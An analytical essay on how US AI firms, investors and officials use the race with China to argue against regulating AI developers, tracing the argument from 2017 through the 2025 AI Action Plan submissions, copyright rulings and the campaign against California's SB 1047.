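# The race with China as an argument against restricting US AI developers

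## The argument, the firms that use it, and the projects it might affect

Since the late 2010s, American technology companies, their investors and many US officials have answered proposals to regulate artificial intelligence by warning that Chinese developers will overtake American ones if the United States restricts its own. The race argument is the claim that the United States should reject a given constraint on its AI developers because the constraint would help China take the lead in AI. A constraint is any rule that limits what a US firm may build, train on, release or sell, such as a mandatory safety test or a limit on copyrighted training data. The firms with the most at stake are the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models.

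American business and political leaders often invoke the AI race in slogans that leave out most of the reasoning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Donald Trump, who has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

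### The form of the argument

Spelled out, the race argument has three premises:

1. China is racing for the lead in AI and is close behind.
2. The proposed constraint would slow US firms more than Chinese ones.
3. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the constraint would prevent.

From these it follows that the United States should reject the constraint.

A hypothetical case shows how much each premise matters. Suppose Congress wants every frontier developer to have an outside laboratory test each new model for two months before release, and US models are six months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that delays US firms by u months and Chinese firms by c months changes a lead of L months to L − (u − c). If this rule delays US firms by two months and Chinese firms not at all, the lead falls from six months to four. If the wait also delays work on each successor model, the lead shrinks by another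 two months with each generation and is gone after three. Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be very bad then has a serious case against the rule.

The conclusion no longer follows if the facts differ in any of several ways. If Chinese firms are three years behind, or are focusing on factory automation rather than general models, a six-month US delay would not benefit China. If developers can train the next model while the laboratory tests the last one, each release comes two months later but the delays don't accumulate. If Chinese developers learn by copying released American models, a delayed release delays them too, so c rises along with u. And if the test would catch a model able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the harm it prevents may exceed any harm China would do with a short lead. The rule might still be a bad one for reasons unrelated to China, such as its cost.

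Not everyone who thinks China is close behind the US concludes that the US should avoid restricting its AI developers. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, put the US lead at about six months at a Harvard forum in October 2026, but cautioned that the push to stay ahead should not come at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

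The closest scholarly treatment is *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), in which Abiri, a law professor, attacks a broader doctrine called "Regulation Sacrifice". According to Abiri, people who hold this doctrine think a country gains more security from each month it saves than from anything oversight could do to make AI less dangerous. A lobbyist against a single bill needs to claim only that the bill would do more harm by reducing the US lead than it would prevent.

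Abiri raises a question the three premises leave out, which is whether a lead would last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that trading permanent safety for an advantage of a few months makes no sense. Whether that objection succeeds depends on what one thinks the race is for. Some people expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches human experts at most cognitive work, to gain lasting dominance over the rest. For them, a country only needs to be ahead when AGI is first built. For someone who expects AI to spread through the economy as electricity did, a lead of a few months is worth little to either side.

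### Motive and truth

Using the race argument as leverage means using it to obtain a policy outcome, whether or not one believes it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. An official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to New Yorker reporting recounted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That conclusion concerns Altman's reasons for making the claim. Whether China had such a project is a separate question, to be settled with evidence from China. Even a general with no financial stake can sincerely believe in a project that does not exist.

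Most people who make this argument probably have mixed motives. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a 2024 opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, describes the desires for profit and for American military superiority as "often intertwined" in the same people and think tanks. One rough test of motive is whether speakers keep making the argument when it works against their interests. Whether the argument is true doesn't depend on who makes it, and has to be checked separately for each premise and each restriction.

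### Origins, 2017 to early 2025

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion renminbi. The State Council also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top researchers fell far short of demand. The goals for 2025 included the first AI laws and a capacity for safety assessment. The plan supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI, but it counts against the claim that China was close to leading in 2017 and is hard to reconcile with the picture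 of a rival that has no rules.

American readers focused on China's ambition. A sponsored article in The Atlantic by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Technology companies soon began using the idea of a race with China in domestic policy debates, and Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traces the argument's later use in debates over antitrust and privacy law. In 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a white paper opposing a set of competition bills on national security grounds. Twelve former defence officials then signed a letter with similar wording, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations with links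 to or funding from Big Tech. President Biden rejected the argument in his July 2021 order on competition, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. By then, Beijing was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent.

The most influential official statement of the premise about China came the same year from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that they took seriously China's ambition to pass the United States within a decade. In this early use of the race argument, they called for a larger state and asked mostly for public money and direction: $40 billion for AI research as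 a "modest down payment", perhaps $35 billion for domestic chip factories, a new White House council on technology, and a federal partnership with US companies. They dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy" as a luxury.

Two product releases then changed the argument. The first was ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, a month after the Biden administration imposed broad export controls limiting sales of advanced chips and related technology to China. Transformer reports that three ideas then spread among US policymakers: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would hold a lasting advantage. Competition with China had until then been about industry and weapons. These ideas turned it into a race to build AGI and gave policymakers a reason to think every month mattered.

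The Chinese startup DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, narrowing the apparent gap between China and the United States in AI. Within days, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 was released, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said the model proved Trump right because the order had "hamstrung" American companies. A strong Chinese model is evidence that China is close, but not that Biden's order had slowed American companies down.

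### Who uses the argument, and what they gain

The most direct study of the argument's users is *When the Chips Are Down*, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell posted in April 2026. It traces the history of how technology companies and the people around them have used the story of a race, and compares that story with the policies they wanted: export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Transformer's article, written by one of the four, draws much of its material from the study.

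In that account, each group that uses the argument has something different to gain. Developers want freedom from rules and help with their costs, and OpenAI repeated its 2017 pitch in its 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited China in support of tighter chip controls, which hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic and Nvidia start from the same premise about the rivalry and reach opposite conclusions that suit their own interests, though one of them may still be right.

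Investors who make this argument gain when their holdings rise in value. Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" is Chinese global dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The argument also helps defence contractors sell their products. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and declared in a full-page newspaper advertisement after Trump's 2025 inauguration that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive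 makes the same case, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Officials gain budgets and a cause that both parties support. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Some officials also used to work for the firms. Trump's appointees include a former partner at Andreessen's firm and a former managing director of Scale AI.

Matching statements to contracts shows who benefited, but it cannot show that talk of China won the contracts, since Palantir might have sold the same software to a Pentagon worried about Russia. Better evidence of influence comes from people who have seen the argument work. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, calls it an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their position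 when he raises China, though this is his own account of his persuasiveness. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft in 2024 that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". He later co-wrote the 2026 study, so his remark and the study should not count as independent evidence.

Researchers also disagree about who persuaded whom. According to the title of the Transformer article, Silicon Valley sold the race to Washington. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of the academic and policy literature, traces the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who treat AI as a security matter, and lists commercial interest as one of the critics' charges. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied one place where industry and government met, six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21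 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and that participants portrayed rival approaches to regulation as anything from infeasible to anti-American. With those witnesses, senators would have struggled to form a view of the race without the companies' influence.

The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation funded two of the research organizations that shaped Biden's China strategy, paid for fellows in Congress and federal agencies, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. To its credit, the article is open about the foundation's role, but the history it gives comes from inside one of the camps it describes. Abiri teaches at Peking University. These ties don't refute the critics' claims, just as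 Andreessen's portfolio doesn't refute his.

### From free firms to state projects

All these uses of the argument assume that private companies run the race, which is less certain than it was. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the balance between AI firms and the state as unsettled and cites the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026.

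Governments could take more control of AI development in several ways. In soft nationalization, the government gradually gains control over private AI firms through contracts, access rules, security requirements or equity, short of a full takeover. Nationalization transfers a firm's ownership or its final decision rights to the government. A national project goes further, absorbing or displacing the private developers in a single US frontier effort under government direction. In an allied project, the United States and partner countries would jointly run a single frontier effort without China, while a global project would include China. Amodei's 2024 proposal for an "entente", in which allied democracies scale up AI quickly and deny rivals the chips, falls short of an allied project because the allies would coordinate without merging their work.

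The race argument bears on all of these, and it can support a state programme as well as oppose regulation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. The commission started from the same premise that companies use against regulation. If beating China matters enough to override safety rules, it is hard to see why it should not also override shareholders' control or justify ending the duplication of effort among rival firms. Companies have strengthened this reasoning by presenting themselves as what the AI Now Institute describes as "strategic national assets", which governments do not usually leave to their owners in an emergency.

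A company facing a government takeover can make the same argument against nationalization, saying that the government would slow it down and China would pass it. An official who also fears China can reply that one guarded, well-funded project would move faster and leak less than several competing firms. They disagree about whether a state project would be faster and more secure than the companies it replaced, which can't be settled from the argument's three premises.

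## The 2025 submissions to the US AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should contain, and it accepted replies until 15 March. The request was open-ended but listed data centres, chips, open-source development and procurement among its topics, according to the law firm Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*, which gives an early count of the replies. The government's archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* the request, holds 10,068 replies.

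The White House took US dominance as the goal and asked which actions would secure it, and how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. A company that disliked a rule therefore only had to connect it to the race with China. DeepSeek had made this easier by releasing R1 less than eight weeks before the deadline. Just Security compared a selection of the replies and found concern about China in nearly all of them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (a civil liberties group) and two Washington think tanks also raised it, arguing that the United States had to stay at the forefront of open models, whose weights anyone can download, because developing countries might otherwise adopt Chinese ones.

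### OpenAI's case, request by request

OpenAI's fifteen-page reply is dated 13 March. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, makes five groups of requests in it and ties each to China. His premise is that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He does not estimate the lead in months or specify how to measure it. He cites R1 as evidence, and rates it as no better than several American models.

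Lehane begins with state laws. He writes that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that American states want to pass AI laws that are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He proposes that companies instead work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", keeping it informed about new risks and capabilities and using test facilities on secure federal premises. In return, they would get classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts, and relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills then before state legislatures. They would also be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule is California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

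The 781 were bills, and most bills never become law. Lehane also concedes in a footnote that only Congress can override state legislation, so the White House could not grant OpenAI's main request on its own. The larger gap is in the argument's second premise, that the constraint would slow US firms more than Chinese ones. Lehane may be right that a Californian law would not delay a laboratory in Hangzhou, but he never estimates how long any state law would delay OpenAI. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether the laws threaten the US lead.

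Lehane goes much further on copyright. Fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law, allows some uses of protected works without permission, and AI companies rely on it to defend training on unlicensed books and articles. Lehane describes a "copyright arbitrage" that works like the regulatory kind. He argues that Chinese developers are unlikely to respect copyright whatever the democracies decide, so a strict rule would hold back only American laboratories and do little for authors. If Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lose fair use, he writes, "the race for AI is effectively over".

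That conclusion leaves out licensing. Without fair use, a developer could still get the data by paying for it, though this would take money and time. More than 400 Hollywood figures made this point in their own reply, which Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes. The columnist, who discloses ties to Anthropic and to The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, calls it "absurd" to suggest that America would immediately lose to China if it had to pay for data.

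Google made the case more carefully in its own submission, warning of unpredictable and lengthy negotiations with rights holders. A developer that needs millions of works from hundreds of thousands of owners might well lose months this way. But the race would be "effectively over" only if the delay were longer than the whole American lead, and OpenAI does not seem to have fully believed that it would be. Lehane also asks for wider access to government data, which he says would matter most if changes in copyright law restricted what American companies could train on. A company that expected to lose the race at that point would not need the extra data.

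His copyright requests to the government are mild by comparison and don't include a statute or an executive order. He asks officials to shape international talks, check whether foreign countries are limiting American companies' access to data, follow domestic lawsuits, and weigh in where they see important principles at risk.

Lehane's export requests concern the diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced American chips countries outside the top tier could buy. Lehane would keep the tiers and leave China in the bottom one, but move many more countries to the top tier and abolish the caps on computing power there. He argues that the rest of the world will build on either American or Chinese systems, so the United States should aim at "winning diffusion" as well as denying China chips.

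OpenAI asks for constraints in its submission as well as opposing them. It wants the chip controls on China to continue and perhaps to cover the chips that companies use to run models at scale. It also wants coordinated bans on Huawei's chips, and its suggested security rules for top-tier countries include a ban on Chinese models that violate users' privacy. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek for users in those countries. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media (2025) that bringing up Chinese models was a "competitive play" by a company that DeepSeek threatened. That description fits the proposed ban on Chinese models better than any other request in the document.

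On infrastructure, Lehane warns that hundreds of billions of dollars are waiting to be invested in AI projects and will go to ones backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States is slow. He asks for a National Transmission Highway Act to speed up the construction of power lines, which can take ten years or more, and for AI Economic Zones where builders could skip parts of environmental review, possibly under a national security waiver. On government adoption, he points to China's ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces, and says American agencies need 12 to 18 months to clear a cloud product that private companies clear in one to three. He suggests a faster route for suppliers that meet criteria OpenAI would have met easily, including US incorporation and a model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark.

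The later items on the list depend less on China. The argument about copyright arbitrage requires a foreign rival, but a government that takes eighteen months to approve software would have a problem even without one.

### Purchase guarantees, classified work and the "Compact for AI"

OpenAI's submission asks Washington for protection from state regulation and also for help financing and equipping AI infrastructure. Lehane backs a sovereign wealth fund, which would invest public money in AI infrastructure, and purchase guarantees, under which the government would commit in advance to buying computing capacity. He also backs tax credits and loans, and presents all of these as ideas the administration had already proposed. He wants officials to help data centres get gas turbines, transformers and switchgear sooner by using Title I of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the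 government make suppliers fill certain orders first.

Lehane asks the government to fund custom models trained on secret data for tasks with no commercial market, such as classified nuclear work. He notes that this would probably mean installing the model's weights on the agencies' premises. He also wants faster security clearances for laboratories that take part, and suggests one mandate for his own industry, a rule "requiring AI companies to provide meaningful amounts of compute to public universities".

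This gives officials bargaining power, though no say over which models OpenAI builds. A buyer that guarantees demand can attach conditions, a public fund with a stake can ask for a board seat, and an official who sets the order of electrical transformer deliveries can put a company last. Soft nationalization could begin this way, through contracts and financing that a company requested. Lehane's proposal works for OpenAI only if the state provides a great deal of help and asks for little control in exchange.

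His proposal for allies is a "Compact for AI", under which the United States and partner nations would ease access to capital and supply chains for AI infrastructure and agree on common standards for protecting data centres and the technology inside them. The compact could later grow into a global network that would compete with China's own infrastructure alliances. It falls well short of an allied project, because members would share money, parts and security standards but would not merge laboratories or jointly decide which models to train. OpenAI would still compete with Google and Anthropic. The proposal shows a frontier developer using the rivalry with China to argue for new international institutions, so long as they build data centres and leave the developers independent.

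### How other companies used China

Google's requests overlap heavily with OpenAI's, but Google hardly mentions China. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) asks for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, for fair use, and for relief from chip rules that it says put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google says the American lead in global competition "is not assured", but it names China only when it asks the Patent Office to preserve a procedure for challenging patents granted in error. Foreign holders, including Chinese ones, could use such patents to block American developers. Google also asks that developers not be liable when customers misuse a model, and says some disclosure rules would show adversaries how to get around a model's protections.

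If Google could make most of OpenAI's requests without citing China, the requests probably come from what large AI companies have in common, and the rivalry is one of several ways to argue for them. The rivalry can still be real, but this suggests that without China in the debate, the companies would have asked for much the same things using different arguments.

Meta built its case around open models. In the passages Platformer quotes, it called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and said that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds. But people in China can download open models too, and Platformer notes that researchers had already used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Open release may well shorten the American lead in capability. Meta's argument works only if the race is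 about whose systems the rest of the world adopts, in which case a shorter lead could be worth accepting. Meta also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, and warned that differing state rules would raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*.

Microsoft wanted more countries in the diffusion rule's top tier but stricter enforcement of the requirement that cutting-edge chips go only to data centres the US government has certified. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from renting chips through small data centre operators in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions, Fortune (2025) reports, citing a blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, would lose little if those small operators closed. *Winning the AI race*, Microsoft's Senate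 testimony, describes the contest as one "that no company or country can win by itself".

The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spoke for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argue that a start-up with no lawyer on staff cannot cope with rules that a large company can absorb, and that imposing such rules would risk surrendering the US lead, particularly to China. They want the federal government to lead in regulating AI models, states to police harmful conduct within their borders, and harmful uses to be punished under existing law. They also say R1 showed that failing to put competitiveness first may let other nations catch up. David Sacks had drawn much the same lesson from R1. R1 gives little support to either claim, because the United States had very little AI regulation at the time.

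Anthropic (2025) had replied on 6 March, a week before OpenAI and Google.

| Company | Constraint opposed | Constraint requested | Use of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in Lehane's submission | State AI laws; limits on training data; chip caps for friendly countries | Continued chip controls on China; bans on Huawei chips and some Chinese models; compute from AI companies for universities | Central to all five groups of requests |
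| Anthropic | Slow permits for power and data centres; no AI rule | Wider chip controls, including on the H20; agreements against smuggling; security standards for AI data centres; mandatory tests if evidence of grave risk appears | Reason for tighter controls, government testing and laboratory security |
| Google | State laws on frontier models; limits on training data; diffusion rule; developer liability for misuse; broad disclosure | Better-funded chip enforcement; interoperability rules for government cloud suppliers | By name only on patents; otherwise a general "global AI competition" |
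| Meta, as Platformer and PYMNTS report | Export controls on open models; differing state rules; copyright limits | None reported | Chinese open models will set the world's standard |
| Microsoft, as Fortune and PYMNTS report | Narrow top tier in the diffusion rule | Enforcement of certified data centres; laws against deepfake fraud | Chinese firms rent restricted chips through third countries |
| Andreessen Horowitz, in Ramaswamy and colleagues' summary | State regulation of models; compliance duties on developers; copyright limits | Enforcement of existing law against harmful uses | Burdens on start-ups would hand China the lead |

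### Anthropic's case for more government

Anthropic started from the same premise and used equally martial language, but it asked the government to do more. It told the White House that AI systems able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could arrive in late 2026 or 2027, that the government should treat this technology as "a critical national asset", and that America must remain "dominant over China".

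Anthropic wanted the US to extend its export controls to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced for the Chinese market. It conceded that the H20 was weaker than the leading H100 for initial training, but said it excelled at generating text, which developers do in huge quantities during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Anthropic also wanted to reduce the number of H100s that buyers in middle-tier countries could order without review, which then stood at 1,700, worth about $40 million. It proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips.

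By the logic of the race argument, granting these requests would lengthen the lead. Chip controls on China delay Chinese developers but barely slow American ones. Guarding a laboratory slows American developers somewhat, but Anthropic points out that a rival that stole a single frontier model would get the product of all the chips that export controls had denied it. If guards and encryption prevent even one such theft, they could easily delay Chinese developers more than American ones.

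Government testing is harder to defend on those terms, since a test can delay an American release. Anthropic defended it by treating Chinese models as a hazard in themselves. Its own evaluation found that R1 answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious, and it wanted the federal government to be able to examine powerful models quickly, whether "foreign or domestic". Anthropic also reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test if evidence of critical risks emerged, but it did not ask for mandatory tests straight away, saying the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that had been testing models by agreement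 with their developers.

Platformer compares this to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, with the safety proposals as the pill and national security as the peanut butter. This also uses national security as leverage, even if Anthropic believed every word. Much of its list also matched its business interests, including the proposals on chips, 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 and rapid adoption of AI across federal agencies. The testing proposals are better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would have been among the first companies to face a mandatory test. It did not ask for preemption or for help on copyright, although authors were suing it at the time.

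### What the Action Plan took up

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. The plan has around ninety recommendations, and Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out key parts of it, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

The most successful requests were those that many companies shared and that the president could grant on his own authority. The White House promised faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. It encouraged open models, as Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had asked, and quicker adoption of AI in government, particularly in the Defense Department, as the law firm Paul Hastings notes. It also proposed export packages of American chips, models and software for allied countries. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes these packages as an attempt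 to make US technology the global standard, which is close to what OpenAI meant by winning diffusion. The Commerce Department had already announced in May that it was withdrawing the diffusion rule, including its tiers and caps.

Anthropic got more of what it wanted than one might expect from an administration so hostile to regulation. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan covers evaluations of AI systems, national security assessments, biosecurity and research into how models work internally. It also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls and for new controls on components of the machines that make chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*. But Anthropic lost on the H20, because the administration had told Nvidia earlier that month that it would license sales of the chip to China.

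The White House adopted a weaker form of preemption. Because the president could not override state laws, it proposed denying federal funds to states with burdensome AI rules, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation. In December 2025 Trump went further with an order that threatened to withhold funding and told the attorney general to sue states, The Daily Upside reports. The White House also adopted only part of the Compact for AI, in which OpenAI had proposed easing access to capital and supply chains among allies. Under the export packages, allies would mostly be customers for American systems.

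The plan left out OpenAI's proposals for purchase guarantees, a sovereign wealth fund and priority for turbines and transformers. It set no target like the 50 gigawatts Anthropic proposed, and it did not mention copyright.

OpenAI had attached its most extreme claim about China to fair use, but the White House plan, titled *Winning the Race*, made no recommendations on copyright. The China argument was much weaker for permitting reform, yet the president signed an executive order on it the day the plan was published. Legal authority explains these results better than the strength of the appeal to China does. Presidents can speed up federal permits and put pressure on states, but they cannot rewrite the Copyright Act or abolish a state law.

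### Evidence of influence

The overlap between the companies' requests and the plan is weak evidence that the submissions changed anything, because the companies and the administration already agreed on much of it. Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order, and Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", so the companies knew what the administration wanted to hear when they wrote. The White House plainly had some influence on the submissions. OpenAI opened its submission with a line from Trump's executive order, and Google quoted Vance on the need to "catch lightning in a bottle".

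DeepSeek did not prompt most of the requests. Lehane says that OpenAI's proposals come from its Economic Blueprint or, on copyright, update it. OpenAI (2025) released that document in January, a week before R1 appeared. Platformer notes that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before the company was widely known. OpenAI could answer that it was already worried about China, as Sam Altman's 2017 warnings to intelligence officers suggest. In either case, R1 strengthened OpenAI's argument for proposals it had already made.

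Good evidence shows that AI companies had access to the administration. Lehane called it "incredibly accessible" for detailed conversations about AI strategy, in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. After the plan came out, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission, but asked for stricter export controls and for transparency standards. OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office in October that it was pleased with the plan and asked for more action on energy. In Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*, Meta executive Joel Kaplan welcomed the plan and named China as the US's top AI rival. All of them had reason to flatter the administration, and Anthropic and OpenAI also had reason to present themselves as influential.

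A better test is whether the plan contains an unusual idea that one company had put forward. OpenAI's most distinctive proposals, such as Defense Production Act priority for transformers, are missing. The nearest match is Anthropic's request for threat-sharing channels between AI laboratories and the intelligence agencies, modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers that other industries use. The White House recommended creating such a centre for AI. Officials could easily have thought of this themselves, because American industries have had these centres since the late 1990s.

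A change in the administration's position after the submissions would also be some evidence of their influence. Semafor reported such a change on exports. The administration had looked likely to continue Biden's policy of containing China by limiting exports of American technology, but the plan took what Semafor calls a "more the merrier" approach to spreading it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all asked for a move in that direction, as had Nvidia, which had the most to gain. Companies could also exert influence through personal ties. Trump's appointees included a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, who could make the firm's views known without a public submission. At most, the record supports the conclusion that the companies had ready access to officials who already agreed with them on most points, and that they may have filled in some details.

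### The copyright request in the courts

The plan did not address copyright, but Trump did in a speech the day it came out. He derided strict enforcement against companies that train models on other people's work, as Wilson Sonsini reports, and remarked that China was not paying for such material either. OpenAI had made the same argument. Trump's remarks had no legal effect. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that the plan may have omitted copyright because of the limits of executive authority. The omission left the question to the courts and the Copyright Office, which advises Congress on the law.

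The Copyright Office had already disappointed the companies with a draft report, released on 9 May 2025, which concluded that some training would count as fair use and some would not. The office thought commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce competing material went beyond the doctrine's established limits, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. It also responded to the argument from competitiveness, reasoning that supporting both the technology and the creative industries would best serve American leadership in AI. The White House dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. The timing is suspicious, but it does not establish that the report was the reason.

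In June two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other. William Alsup, in a case brought by authors against Anthropic, held that training a model on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs had not presented evidence that Meta's model harmed the market for their books, but he added that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He also called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. If the works were as necessary as the companies said, he reasoned, firms expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay for them.

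That reasoning addresses a step missing from OpenAI's submission, and Anthropic soon provided a partial test of it. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. It kept releasing new models that autumn, so a payment of that size did not take a leading American developer out of the race. A start-up could not have afforded it, however, and the settlement covered past copying without licensing future training, so it does not show what a general duty to pay would cost.

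By the end of 2025 no federal appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use, and The New York Times's suit against OpenAI was still before a trial judge. In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress for a national AI law, the White House took the view that such training is lawful but left the question to the courts. OpenAI's prediction about losing fair use therefore remained untested. The early rulings had mostly favoured the developers on training itself. The judges in those cases considered how a model uses a book and whether it harms the book's market, and did not need to assess the US lead over China.

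## The campaign against state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI was fighting an AI bill in California, its home state, seven months before it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, had introduced the bill, Senate Bill 1047, that February. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to publish and follow a written safety plan, undergo a yearly outside audit, and build a way to shut down any model still under their control, according to Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid enabling catastrophes such as a biological attack, and the state could have taken them to court if they refused to test. Kohler and Klaus point out that developers already have a duty to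 take reasonable care under American tort law. In their view, the bill mostly clarified what that duty involves.

Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models and that this was therefore the worst time to add burdens. The firm also warned that California could lose developers to other states and countries, including China. But the companies it cited as having already moved or expanded elsewhere, Apple, HP and Tesla, had gone to places like North Carolina and Texas. When a developer moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the American lead doesn't change.

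OpenAI (2024) made a more moderate case. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models, because a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI. OpenAI's 2025 submission still cited China but no longer proposed that federal rules should replace state ones.

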